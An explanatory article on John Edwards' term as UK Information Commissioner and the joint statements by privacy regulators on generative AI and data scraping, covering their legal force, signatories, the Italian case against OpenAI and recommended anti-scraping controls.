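# John Edwards, the ICO and joint statements by privacy regulators on generative AI and data scraping

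## Who speaks in a joint statement: Edwards, the ICO and the regulators' groups

John Edwards was the UK's Information Commissioner from January 2022 to June 2026, heading the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data protection regulator. During his term, the ICO joined privacy regulators from other countries in a series of public statements on generative AI and on data scraping. The regulators explained how they read existing privacy law and what they expect of AI developers, social media companies and other organisations, and in some statements they also made promises about their own work.

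Joint statements are easy to misattribute. A sentence in one may be Edwards' own view, his office's view, or only wording that twenty authorities could agree on. A text that his deputy signed is not reliable evidence of what Edwards himself thought. Companies also can't rely on a joint statement to learn what UK law requires, because regulators wrote it to fit a dozen legal systems.

Personal data is information about an identified or identifiable living person, whether or not it is public, so a name and photograph on an open profile count. A data protection authority is a public body that supervises and enforces privacy law in its jurisdiction. The UK's main privacy law is the UK GDPR, which Parliament kept from EU law after Brexit and has since amended. Generative AI means systems that produce text, images or other content after training on large datasets. The ICO's *Joint statement on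 data scraping and data protection* (2023) describes data scraping as "an automated way to pull large amounts of information from the web". The regulators' scraping statements cover only personal data and exclude indexing by search engines. Generative AI and data scraping overlap because developers train language models partly on scraped pages.

### Edwards and his office

Edwards had been New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner for eight years when he began a five-year term as the sixth UK Information Commissioner on 4 January 2022. He had also chaired the international body now called the Global Privacy Assembly, according to a conference biography, *Mr John Edwards*. The ICO confirmed his resignation on 19 June 2026, after a workplace investigation found that his behaviour had fallen short of the standard for a public official (Muncaster, 2026, *Information Commissioner Resigns After Workplace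 Investigation*).

Throughout Edwards's term the ICO was a corporation sole, a legal person that consists of one office-holder. The law gave every statutory power to the Information Commissioner, with no board to share it, so a deputy who signed a statement was acting for an office that in law was Edwards. The law firm Stevens & Bolton wrote in *The ICO publishes a joint statement with other jurisdictions* (2024) that "the Information Commissioner" had recently signed a scraping statement, although the name on the document is the deputy's. That wording is defensible as a description of the office, but Edwards did not sign the statement himself.

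Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the Information Commission replaced the corporation sole and took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026. Its executive and non-executive members are collectively responsible for decisions, but the regulator's role and powers stay the same, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

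Edwards had expected to lead the new board and introduced himself as its chair in a February speech, *John Edwards speaks at IAPP UK Intensive 2026* (Edwards, 2026). After he left, the government advertised the post with a deadline of 19 August, according to the ICO's *Seven Non-Executive Members appointed to Information Commission Board* (2026). Recruitment was still under way on 30 September. On 26 November, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Independent review of culture at the Information Commission launched* (2026) described a board of seven non-executive members and an interim chief executive, and mentioned no chair. The change of legal form is complete, but the post of chair still appears to be vacant.

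### The G7 Roundtable and the Global Privacy Assembly

Most of the statements came from two standing forums, which differ a good deal in size and in how they agree on a common text.

The smaller group is the G7 Roundtable, the yearly meeting of the data protection authorities of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK, the US and the EU. Schlegel's *G7 DPAs define priorities for the coming year* lists these members in an account of the third meeting, held in Tokyo in June 2023. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2025) dates the first meeting to 2021, when the UK held the G7 presidency. The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities (2024) cite a communiqué from that meeting, held on 7 and 8 September 2021. The Roundtable therefore began a few months before Edwards' term.

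Since 2022 the Roundtable has had working groups on cross-border data flows, emerging technologies and enforcement cooperation. The French authority, CNIL (2026), notes that the ICO chairs the emerging technologies group. In 2023 the G7 authorities assigned further work on generative AI to this group and one other. The UK therefore probably plays a larger part in the Roundtable's AI work than its single seat would suggest, though the published texts do not show who drafted what.

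The Global Privacy Assembly (GPA) is the worldwide association of data protection authorities. *GPA 2025* (2025), by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, puts the GPA's membership at over 140 authorities from more than 90 countries. The statements discussed here came from its International Enforcement Cooperation Working Group (IEWG). The group drafts or coordinates a text, and each authority then decides whether to sign. An IEWG statement therefore represents only the authorities that signed it.

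Only twelve authorities signed the first scraping statement in August 2023. WSGR Data Advisor's *Global regulators highlight potential harms of data scraping and best practices* (2023), a law firm's commentary, noted that two GPA members, the US Federal Trade Commission and the California Privacy Protection Agency, had not signed. It suggested that the reason was the First Amendment, the US constitutional protection of speech, which has led American states to exclude much publicly available information from their privacy laws. Yet the Federal Trade Commission belongs to the G7 Roundtable and co-chairs its enforcement group. So the "privacy regulators" who wrote about generative AI in June 2023 differed from those who wrote about scraping two months later, though the ICO was in both groups.

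### What a joint statement is, and what force it has in the UK

In a joint statement, several authorities publish shared expectations. The statement creates no new legal duties and gives its signatories no new powers, so a company does not break the law merely by ignoring it.

In the *Joint statement on data scraping and the protection of privacy* (2023), the signatories explained that they had phrased their expectations as recommendations, using the word "should". They added that many of these were already explicit statutory requirements in particular jurisdictions, or that courts and authorities might interpret them as such. A UK reader therefore needs to check each "should" against the UK GDPR.

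Two recommendations in the same statement get their binding force from the UK GDPR, one directly and the other only through interpretation. The signatories wanted websites to notify regulators where scraping amounts to a data breach. Article 33 of the UK GDPR requires an organisation to report a personal data breach within 72 hours where feasible, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. The signatories also wanted companies to designate a team or specific roles to deal with scraping. No article of the UK GDPR mentions such a team, but Article 32 requires security measures appropriate to the risk, and the ICO could treat the absence of anyone in charge as a sign that a company's measures were inadequate.

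A statement can still matter indirectly. When the ICO sets a fine, it must consider whether the infringement was intentional or negligent. The signatories sent the 2023 statement directly to the owners of YouTube, TikTok, Facebook, LinkedIn, Weibo and X, so those companies would have trouble arguing that they were unaware of the regulators' concerns.

Commentary often confuses joint statements with other kinds of document. The law itself is the UK GDPR and the Data Protection Act 2018, which the courts and the ICO enforce. The ICO's guidance explains how it interprets that law. Like joint statements, ordinary guidance is not binding, though a few statutory codes, such as the ICO's Children's code for online services, carry more weight because section 127 of the 2018 Act requires courts to take their relevant provisions into account. Because the ICO writes guidance for a single legal system,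 it can be far more specific than a joint statement, for instance about which lawful basis (one of the grounds that the UK GDPR requires for any use of personal data) an AI developer may rely on. In the *Concluding joint statement on data scraping and the protection of privacy* (2024), the signatories distinguished their statement from guidance and told companies that train AI to follow regulators' guidance where it exists.

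GPA members adopt resolutions as an assembly at their annual conference. In Seoul in September 2025, they unanimously adopted two on AI, one about human oversight of decisions and one about personal data in model training, according to Hong Kong's privacy commissioner (PCPD, *Privacy Commissioner Signs a Global Joint Statement on Privacy-protecting AI*, 2025). A resolution has a better claim than a joint statement to represent regulators worldwide, but it has no more force in UK law.

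In joint investigations, unlike joint statements, the authorities use their statutory powers. The ICO and its Canadian counterpart jointly investigated a breach at the genetic testing company 23andMe that affected nearly 7 million people, and announced their findings in June 2025. They shared the fact-finding, but any penalty depended on each country's law. The ICO fined the company £2.31 million, whereas the Canadian commissioner had no power to fine it.

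An enforcement notice is an order to a named organisation under section 149 of the 2018 Act. The recipient can appeal to a tribunal. If it disobeys, the ICO can fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In 2022 the ICO issued a notice to Clearview AI, a US company that had scraped billions of face images from public websites. The notice ordered Clearview to stop collecting UK residents' data and to delete what it held, and the ICO also fined it £7.5 million. Clearview appealed, the ICO appealed in turn, and in February 2026 Edwards said the case was still waiting for the Court of Appeal.

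Four years of litigation over one company help to explain why regulators issue non-binding statements. In October 2024 the signatories to the data scraping statement thanked the platforms for discussions that had let the regulators develop expectations "without the need for formal, resource-intensive enforcement action".

### Whose name is on each statement

The ICO joined seven main statements on AI and scraping under Edwards. Two of them share the same text.

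| Statement | Forum | Authorities | Who signed for the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 June 2023, generative AI | G7 Roundtable, Tokyo | Those of seven countries and the EU | No personal names on the published text |
| 24 August 2023, data scraping | IEWG | 12 | Stephen Bonner, Deputy Commissioner |
| 11 October 2024, role of data protection authorities in AI | G7 Roundtable | Those of seven countries and the EU | Issued in the group's name |
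| 28 October 2024, data scraping (concluding statement) | IEWG | 16 | Stephen Bonner, Deputy Commissioner |
| 11 February 2025, data governance for AI | Event at the AI Action Summit, Paris | 5 | John Edwards |
| 17 September 2025, same text as February | Ceremony alongside the GPA conference, Seoul | 20 | John Edwards |
| 23 February 2026, AI-generated imagery | IEWG | 61 | William Malcolm, Executive Director |

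The list is not exhaustive. For example, the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities (2025) adopted another statement in June 2025 on responsible innovation and the protection of children.

The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Statement on Generative AI* (2023), the first in the series, opens with "We, the G7 data protection and privacy authorities" and ends without a signature block. It is evidence of a position that the ICO shared, but none of it can be quoted as Edwards's own words. Even in its August 2023 publicity notice on scraping, the ICO quoted Bonner rather than Edwards.

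Edwards' name does appear on the *Joint statement on building trustworthy data governance frameworks* (2025), alongside those of his counterparts from Korea, France, Ireland and Australia. The five authorities signed it at an event that the French and Korean regulators organised with the OECD, according to the CNIL's *Data governance and AI* (2025). Unlike the other texts, this statement consists mostly of commitments by the regulators themselves, such as developing a shared understanding of the lawful grounds for training AI.

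Fifteen more authorities joined in Seoul that September, and the CNIL's *Joint Statement on Trustworthy Data Governance for AI* (2025) lists all twenty. A copy of the *Joint statement on building trustworthy data governance frameworks* (2025) made for the ceremony includes Edwards' name, but it has only nineteen names, with the Dutch authority missing, and still bears the February date. A printed name also doesn't prove that the person signed. The same copy names Germany's federal commissioner, but the BfDI's *Global Privacy Assembly* (2025), from the commissioner's own office, reports that the deputy signed what is apparently this declaration. The evidence for Edwards is better because the PCPD identified him in the group photograph of the signatories' representatives. He was there, and it is reasonable to count him as the signatory.

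By February 2026 the number of signatories had grown to 61, according to the ICO's *International Data Protection Authorities issue joint statement on privacy risks* (2026). Some signatories are not national authorities. The signature pages of the *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy* (2026) include four Canadian provinces and two EU bodies, and Australia appears only through the state of Queensland. No US or Japanese authority signed, although both countries belong to the G7 Roundtable.

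Malcolm signed the statement for the UK and supplied the ICO's comment. Two days later Edwards gave his London speech and mentioned the ICO's ongoing investigation into Grok, the AI system of Elon Musk's company xAI, and its potential to produce harmful sexualised content from personal data. The speech can be cited for Edwards's remarks on AI-generated imagery, but the statement can be cited only for the ICO's position while he was Commissioner.

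By that standard, Edwards personally endorsed one text in the table, which he signed on two occasions. He was one of five signatories the first time and one of twenty the second. No particular sentence in the text is attributed to him, so his own reasoning has to come from his speeches and interviews.

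## The G7 statement of 2023: existing privacy law already covers generative AI

When the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities met in Tokyo in June 2023, ChatGPT had been public for less than seven months and no G7 country had passed a law written for generative AI. In their statement of 21 June, they took the view that developers already had legal duties, whatever AI-specific rules governments might add later: "Current law applies to generative AI products and uses".

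The G7 statement contains the parts of an argument that existing privacy law covers generative AI, though the regulators did not set that argument out. Generative AI uses personal data at three points: in the datasets on which developers train and test a model, in people's conversations with the finished product, and in the content it generates. Privacy law governs the use of personal data whatever the technology. The UK GDPR, for example, covers any processing by automated means, and its recitals call for "technologically neutral" protection. So a developer that uses personal data at any of these points has to comply with privacy law now, before any AI act exists.

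Outputs are the least obvious of the three, because a chatbot may produce a sentence about someone that appears in no source. The authorities counted such sentences as personal information too, which fits the usual definition, since a false claim about an identifiable person is still information about that person.

Several regulators were already acting on this view. Italy issued an order against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in March 2023, Canadian authorities opened a joint investigation in May, and Japan's authority sent the company a warning letter in June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Japan Privacy Symposium* (2023). All of them relied on laws older than ChatGPT. Edwards was on the panel at that symposium, held the day after the G7 meeting, where Rebecca Kelly Slaughter of the US Federal Trade Commission said that "AI is not a law-free zone". The Italian case,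 however, later proved much harder to win than to open.

### Eight areas of concern

The authorities listed eight areas in which generative AI may put privacy at risk:

- Legal authority: a developer needs a legal ground for using personal data in training, in conversations and in outputs, and the authorities were particularly concerned about children's data.
- Security: attackers may query a model in ways that reconstruct personal data from its training set, a technique known as model inversion. They may also defeat protective measures, such as a filter that stops a chatbot from giving out home addresses.
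- Accuracy and discrimination: personal information that a tool generates should be accurate, complete and up to date, and it should not have discriminatory or unlawful effects.
- Transparency: people should be able to find out how a tool works, especially when an organisation uses it to make decisions about them.
- Documentation: developers should keep technical records throughout development, so that someone can later assess whether the tool complies with the law.
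- Individual rights: people should be able to see their data, have errors corrected, have data erased, and refuse significant decisions that a machine makes alone.
- Accountability: when one company builds its product on another company's model, each should carry an appropriate share of the responsibility.
- Data minimisation: developers should collect only the personal data they need for a specified task. This is awkward for general-purpose models, whose developers don't specify a single task.

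The authorities also said that developers and providers should protect privacy from the design stage onwards and record their choices in a privacy impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people's data. These companies should also enable the businesses that adopt their systems to meet their own obligations. For instance, a hospital that licenses a chatbot can't fully answer a patient's erasure request if the developer gives it no means of doing so.

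Most of these duties carry the word "should". The authorities switched to "must" for complying with existing laws and following applicable privacy principles.

### A false statement about a named person

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely answered that a court had convicted him of murdering two sons and trying to kill a third, and sentenced him to 21 years in prison, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025). The privacy campaign group noyb took his case to the Norwegian data protection authority.

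Holmen's case most clearly concerns accuracy and individual rights. It also concerns legal authority, because OpenAI needs a legal ground for what ChatGPT generates as well as for training, and it is hard to see which ground would cover an invented murder conviction. Transparency matters because readers are less likely to believe the story if they know that a chatbot predicts plausible text. Documentation would become important once a regulator asked how OpenAI had tested for such errors. Accountability would matter if another company had built the chatbot on OpenAI's model, because Holmen would need to know which of the two had to act. Security and data minimisation have little bearing, because the harm came from an invention and nobody extracted real data.

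Even the accuracy point is open to argument. Article 5 of the EU's GDPR requires reasonable steps to erase or correct data that are inaccurate "having regard to the purposes" of the processing. OpenAI argued to the Italian regulator, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, that ChatGPT was not meant as a source of accurate information and that no language model could be 100% accurate. A European task force reported in May 2024 that users were nevertheless likely to take the answers as factually accurate. It recommended explaining clearly how the system generates text, but did not accept this as a substitute for accuracy. The Garante's final decision on ChatGPT, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), includes both positions. The task force's position is stronger, because a warning to readers does little for the person a false statement describes.

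An error in an ordinary database can be corrected by finding the wrong entry and replacing it, but a language model has no entry for Holmen. Its answers depend on billions of parameters adjusted during training, and the murder story probably appears in none of the training documents. Deleting every page about Holmen and retraining the model would therefore be expensive and might not help. Fine-tuning, which is further training on corrected examples, makes the false answer less likely but does not rule it out. A filter that blocks answers about Holmen would keep the story from readers, but it would also block true statements about him, and perhaps about other people with the same name.

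Erasure would cover the output, stored conversations and any personal data about Holmen in the training sets, subject to the law's exceptions. noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and to fine-tune the model. The Irish authority has since taken the lead on the complaint, which noyb still listed as pending ten months after filing it.

The problem also arises with trivial errors. In 2024 noyb complained in Austria on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024), noyb said OpenAI refused to correct or erase the data and called correction impossible.

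### The Italian case and how it ended

The G7 authorities cited only one enforcement case in detail, brought by the Italian regulator, the Garante, against OpenAI. On 20 March 2023 a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats and exposed some subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. Ten days later the Garante provisionally ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It said that OpenAI had no proper privacy notice, no legal basis for training and no age checks, and that ChatGPT gave inaccurate answers about people. The G7 authorities described this as a suspension of "the services that use generative AI in Italy", which is too broad, since the order applied only to OpenAI.

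On 11 April the Garante suspended its order, subject to nine conditions. One required OpenAI to let people in Italy have inaccurate data about them corrected, or erased where correction was technically impossible. OpenAI replied that it was still researching correction. In Tokyo that June, the Garante's vice-president, Ginevra Cerrina Feroni, said OpenAI had made it possible to request deletion because "they say they are technically unable to correct errors", according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

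A day earlier, the G7 authorities had listed rectification among the rights that people must be able to exercise. They had also praised the improvements in Italy without mentioning that OpenAI said it could not provide rectification. By November 2023, OpenAI had qualified this position, telling the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali that it corrected inaccuracies where possible, for example by fine-tuning, and otherwise kept the personal information out of ChatGPT's answers.

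In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. It found that OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 breach to the regulator, identify a legal basis before training, inform people properly, check users' ages, and carry out an information campaign the Garante had ordered earlier. The Garante did not decide whether ChatGPT's false answers broke the accuracy principle. It considered that question far from resolved and treated the alleged violation as ongoing, so it sent the file to Ireland, where OpenAI by then had its EU base.

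The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's main EU establishment on 15 February 2024, while the Italian proceedings were still open. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date. The judge disagreed. Relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, she held that any case without a final decision had to move to the new lead authority. She therefore did not examine OpenAI's nine other grounds of appeal.

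*Establish, Then Escape*, a post by legal scholars on the European Law Blog, calls the court's reasoning on jurisdiction unpersuasive and warns of an enforcement gap for the period when ChatGPT launched. The Garante had not decided whether to appeal when the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) appeared, just after the judgment. The annulled fine had been the only final GDPR decision on that period. But the same commentary credits the temporary ban of 2023 with quick practical results: within weeks, OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people opt out of training and introduced age checks.

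The court ruled only on which authority could enforce current law, so its judgment doesn't refute the claim that the law applies. But one of the grounds it left unexamined bears on that claim. OpenAI had told the Garante that before 30 November 2022 it had no EU establishment, offered no services to people in the EU and did not monitor them, and that the GDPR therefore did not yet cover its work. If that is right, Italy's "current law" did not cover the model's original training, even where the training data described Italians. The G7 statement is weaker because it does not address the possibility that a law covers a technology in general but not a particular foreign company at a particular time.

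### One claim, several legal systems

Another difficulty with the G7 statement is that its signatories enforce very different laws. Its premise that privacy law governs personal data whatever the technology does not hold in the same way in the US, which has no general federal privacy statute. The Federal Trade Commission relies largely on its power against unfair and deceptive business practices. Fortune (2024) noted that the FTC's inquiry into whether ChatGPT's false statements harmed people's reputations was a consumer-protection matter under US law rather than a privacy one. Slaughter could still truthfully say that existing law applied, but an American in Holmen's position has no general federal right to have the error corrected.

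The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *G7 DPAs’ Communiqué* (2023), adopted on the same day as the generative AI statement, acknowledges "the diversity of different personal information protection laws" in a passage about moving data across borders. The generative AI statement contains no such acknowledgement.

The differences matter most for the legal authority to process personal data. The G7 regulators listed this first among their concerns but did not say which legal ground would be enough for training a model. Even Italy's Garante left the choice open in April 2023. It told OpenAI to stop using its contract with users as the basis for training on their data and to rely instead on either consent or legitimate interests, a ground that requires a purpose, a need for the data and a balance against people's rights. Canadian regulators found in May 2026 that ChatGPT had collected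 personal data without valid consent from the outset, according to PPC Land (2026). A company could have a defensible legal basis in one G7 country and none in another. The UK has taken its own position on the lawful basis for scraping.

The best reply is that shared principles can guide companies even where laws differ. Regulators made this point in the *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy* of February 2026, writing that "specific legal requirements vary by jurisdiction" but that fundamental principles should guide every organisation. This is convincing for much of the G7 list, since a developer that secures its model, documents its choices and answers erasure requests will be in a better position almost everywhere. But principles don't settle whether a company may train on a given dataset, and a developer needs to know this before it spends money on training.

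### What later statements added and dropped

Between 2023 and 2025 the regulators' language moved from warning towards support for innovation, and in 2026 it moved partly back. The G7 authorities opened their 2023 statement with "growing concerns" about "risks and potential harms". They mentioned innovation mainly near the end of a list of their activities, which included "supporting innovative AI-based projects and actors".

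The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' next text on AI, the *Statement on the Role of Data Protection Authorities in Fostering Trustworthy AI* (2024), was mostly about their own role. The regulators repeated that current law applies, this time specifying "privacy and data protection laws" and the "development and use" of generative AI. They replaced the eight-part list with an argument that their independence and experience entitled them to a part in governing AI, and a request for "adequate human and financial resources".

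The authorities had an obvious interest in that conclusion, because governments were then deciding who would enforce new AI laws. Their argument still has some merit, since a regulator that already supervises personal data can examine a model during development as well as after release. They added that AI can expose people to stereotyping and discrimination without processing their own data. This limits what privacy law can do, but the authorities presented it as a reason data protection was more critical than ever.

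The change of tone is clearest in the *Joint statement on building trustworthy data governance frameworks*, which Edwards and four other regulators signed in Paris in February 2025. They opened with AI's "immense opportunities for the benefit of humanity" before turning to its risks, and they promised to "reduce legal uncertainties and secure space for innovation". They also went further than the G7 on legal authority by naming "consent, contractual necessity, legitimate interest, or other legal justifications" as possible grounds for training. But they only listed these grounds, and the Garante had already told OpenAI to stop relying on contractual necessity for training on users' data.

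The Paris text omits the rights to correction and erasure, which the G7 had spelled out. Its signatories described hallucination, the production of false content by AI, as a risk "often caused by the inappropriate processing of data". That is doubtful as a general explanation, because a model that predicts likely words can produce a false statement even when its developer has handled the training data properly. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the EU institutions' data protection supervisor, had been more accurate in Tokyo when he said that these programs "are not an encyclopedia".

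In Seoul that September, seven months after Paris, twenty signatories gave the friendlier language wider support. But they repeated the same wording and still did not say which legal ground is sufficient.

Regulators renewed their warnings in February 2026, after users had apparently made sexualised images of real people, including children, with Grok on the social network X. The Irish Data Protection Commission (2026) announced an inquiry into the images on 17 February, and six days later 61 authorities published their statement on AI-generated imagery. They expressed "serious concerns", called for "urgent regulatory attention" and pointed out that making intimate images without consent can be a crime. They wanted developers to build in safeguards, explain what their systems can do, give children extra protection and respond quickly to removal requests. Removal is a more practical remedy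 here than for a chatbot's false statement, because a platform can delete a specific image file. The signatories kept the phrase "innovative and privacy-protective AI" from the title of the Paris statement, but used it to introduce their concerns about harm.

The absence of US and Japanese signatories may explain why the whole G7 group used cautious wording four months later. The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities adopted their *Communiqué* (2026) in Paris on 25 and 26 June, just after Edwards' resignation. In it, they only "take note" of efforts by "some" authorities to act against deepfakes, and they close with a commitment to "promote responsible innovation".

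The authorities first mentioned the opportunities of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision. They then named four possible challenges: the agents' autonomy, more complex supply chains, automated decisions and reduced human intervention. They promised only to keep sharing information "to improve our collective knowledge of these systems". When discussing agents, they did not repeat that current law applies, although the 2023 list already covered two of the four challenges by including accountability along the supply chain and the right to refuse solely automated decisions.

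## The scraping statements of 2023 and 2024: who must protect personal data that is already public

The G7 authorities had addressed companies that build generative AI. Two months later, in August 2023, twelve members of the GPA's enforcement working group addressed hosts, meaning social media companies and other operators of websites where personal data is publicly accessible. Their *Joint statement on data scraping and the protection of privacy*, which Bonner signed for the ICO, does not mention training AI, although ChatGPT had been available for almost nine months.

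The regulators were worried about older abuses of scraped data. Criminals use scraped contact details for phishing and other targeted attacks, or to take out loans in someone else's name. Companies add scraped data to facial recognition databases, foreign governments gather intelligence from it, and marketers use it to send spam.

### The reasoning of August 2023

The argument starts from the premise that in most jurisdictions, privacy law protects personal data even when anyone can read it. That premise is easy to defend in the UK, where the legal definition of personal data does not exclude public information.

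Anyone who scrapes public personal data therefore has to comply with privacy law. Bonner made this point for the UK in the ICO's press notice, saying that organisations "must have a lawful reason for collecting and using people's data", even when the data is public.

The signatories' next premise, that hosts must also protect their users from unlawful scraping by others, is more contentious. Article 5 of the UK GDPR supports it, since it requires "appropriate security", including protection against "unauthorised or unlawful processing", and makes no exception for public data. It is less clear what security is appropriate for a profile that its owner chose to make public. Here the signatories relied on people's expectations. Someone who posts a photograph expects visitors to look at it, but doesn't expect a company to copy it along with millions of others, combine it with data from elsewhere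 and keep it after the account is closed.

Finally, the signatories warned that mass scraping can be a data breach that the host must report. The UK GDPR defines a personal data breach as "a breach of security" that leads to, among other things, unauthorised access. A scraper that gets round a limit with fake accounts fits this definition fairly well. If a scraper opens public pages one after another, the host can argue that nobody breached any security. Oddly, a host with no defences would then have less to report than a careful one. The signatories wrote only that scraping "can" be reportable in many jurisdictions, and Bonner wrote that it "may" be.

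A host might fairly ask why it should answer for someone else's wrongdoing. The *Concluding joint statement on data scraping and the protection of privacy* of October 2024 acknowledged that neither text was "primarily directed at data scrapers", though it told commercial scrapers to obey the law too. It didn't explain the focus on hosts, but there is a good practical reason for it. Scrapers may be anonymous or abroad, and the ICO's long litigation against Clearview AI shows how slow it can be to pursue even a known one, whereas a platform is easy to find and controls its own pages. This justifies asking hosts to act, but the scraper is still the main wrongdoer.

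The duty is also awkward to carry out. Hosts must guard against unlawful scraping, which the signatories defined in 2024 as scraping that violates data protection and privacy laws. Whether scraping is lawful often depends on the scraper's purpose, which a host can't determine from its server logs. The host knows only whether it gave permission, so companies talk about "unauthorised" scraping instead. But a scraper can have the host's permission and still have no lawful basis.

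### Why hosts need several controls at once

The signatories did not think any one safeguard was adequate. They asked hosts to combine several, in proportion to the sensitivity of the data:

- Put a team or particular staff in charge of preventing, detecting and responding to scraping.
- Limit how many profiles one account can view per hour or day.
- Watch for new accounts that look up other users unusually fast.
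- Detect bots, for example with CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from programs), and block the internet addresses they use.
- Take legal action, from cease-and-desist letters to demands that the scraper delete the data and confirm it.
- Notify users and regulators where the law treats the scraping as a breach.

A limit on views isn't enough, because a scraper can use many accounts. Suppose a site has 200,000 public profiles and lets each account view 100 an hour. A scraper with one account would need 2,000 hours, or about 83 days, to copy them all. With 1,000 accounts, it would need two hours.

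| Views allowed per account per hour | 1 account | 50 accounts | 1,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,000 hours (83 days) | 40 hours | 2 hours |
| 10 | 20,000 hours (over 2 years) | 400 hours (17 days) | 20 hours |

If the site cuts the limit to ten views an hour, the scraper with 1,000 accounts still finishes within a day, and the limit inconveniences any recruiter who looks up more than ten people in an hour. If the site instead detects and closes 950 of the 1,000 accounts, the remaining 50 need 40 hours. With both measures they need nearly 17 days, which gives the responsible team time to notice the scraping and the lawyers time to write to the scraper. These figures overstate the protection, because a scraper can keep opening accounts. Slow scraping is also hard to tell from ordinary browsing, as the signatories conceded in 2024. They claimed only that combined controls can be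 particularly effective against mass scraping.

These defences raise a privacy problem of their own, because a host can't spot a bot without monitoring how its users behave. The signatories reminded hosts that this monitoring must comply with privacy law, and recommended telling users about it.

The regulators also advised users to read the site's privacy policy, limit the sensitive information they post and use the privacy settings. The advice is sensible, but it can do little to protect data that a scraper has already copied or that somebody else posted.

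### A month to reply and a year of talks

The signatories gave the six companies that received the statement one month to show how they met its expectations, and warned that they might publish the replies. Over the following months, the signatories talked with "several" of the six. The Mitigating Unauthorized Scraping Alliance (MUSA), an industry body, approached the regulators to offer its views, and so did a commercial scraping company.

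According to the concluding statement, the social media companies generally confirmed that they already used many of the recommended controls. They also described others that make automated copying harder, such as random account URLs and random elements in the page design. They said scraping was difficult to prevent because scrapers keep improving, real users are hard to distinguish from bots, and heavy defences make a site unpleasant to use. The platforms were using AI to detect scrapers, which had begun using AI to imitate people.

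This is the companies' own account, and the regulators didn't say which company had said what. A reader of the concluding statement can't tell which of the six took part or compare X's defences with LinkedIn's. Private talks probably help regulators learn how scraping works, but they are a poor way to hold a company to account, since users never find out whether their own platform fell short.

The regulators were glad to have avoided formal enforcement, but they did not rule it out. In their statement, they warned that inadequate safeguards could lead to enforcement action, and promised further work on compliance, including joint enforcement. Privacy Laws & Business' *16 global DPAs tell social media companies to be mindful* (2024), a trade report, goes too far in reporting them as saying that no formal enforcement was "now needed".

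The group had by then grown from 12 to 16 authorities, with the addition of Guernsey, Israel, Monaco and Spain. Some announcements got the number wrong. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Global privacy authorities issue follow-up joint statement on data scraping* (2024) refers to the commissioner's counterparts from "16 other" authorities, which would make 17. The PCPD's *Data Scraping on Social Media Raises Concerns* (2024) correctly counts Hong Kong's authority and 15 others.

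Spain was the only EU member state among the 16 signatories. Ireland, whose authority leads EU supervision of several of the platforms concerned, did not sign.

### What the regulators added in October 2024

The 2023 statement covered "other websites" regardless of size. In 2024 the signatories said explicitly that small and medium-sized firms must also protect public data. They suggested cheaper tools, such as CAPTCHAs and limits on views, and outside providers, though a firm that hires one remains responsible. They also told organisations to publish only as much personal data as they can adequately protect, which for a small directory site could mean taking pages offline.

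The regulators wrote more about scraping that platforms allow. Several platforms had said they permit it through contracts, which generally require the other party to obey the law. The regulators replied that a contract can't by itself make scraping lawful. A platform that lets an analytics firm collect its users' profiles needs its own lawful basis for giving access, and it must be open about the arrangement and obtain consent where the law requires it. The contract should specify which data the firm may take and for what purposes, and the platform should check that the firm complies.

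The regulators preferred that hosts give any lawful large-scale access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data from another. The host can issue credentials to each API user, log every request and cut off anyone who misuses the data. These controls are not easy to apply to an unknown bot reading public web pages.

But strong blocking can obstruct people with good reasons to scrape, such as researchers who study a platform without its cooperation. The signatories acknowledged the value of such research and noted that Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act can oblige platforms to give researchers access. They cautioned that not every privacy law has an exception for research. This is accurate but does little to help researchers in countries without an access law, who need permission from the company they are studying.

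Blocking may also favour large platforms, which can shut out rival AI developers and train on their own users' posts. The regulators did not discuss competition, but they said that companies must comply with privacy law whether they train AI on scraped data or on data from their own services.

The ICO had some success applying this rule. After LinkedIn halted training on its UK users' data, the law firm RPC's *ICO Statement on Generative AI Model Training* listed what the ICO wanted from such companies, including plain explanations and a simpler way to object. In *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026), the ICO said its engagement had led to changes in generative AI products at Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta. The ICO's conditions protect users, but a platform that meets them still has data that its rivals lack. That is mainly a problem for competition law. In *John Edwards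 speaks at IAPP's Data Protection Intensive UK* (2024), Edwards said that the ICO was preparing a joint statement on AI models with the UK's competition authority.

### The ICO's answer on lawful basis

The 16 authorities wrote that privacy law determines "whether and to what extent" companies may use personal data to develop AI. They did not identify a lawful basis for doing so. The ICO had already begun to answer that question for the UK in a consultation it opened on 15 January 2024 (*Information Commissioner's Office launches consultation series on generative AI*, 2024).

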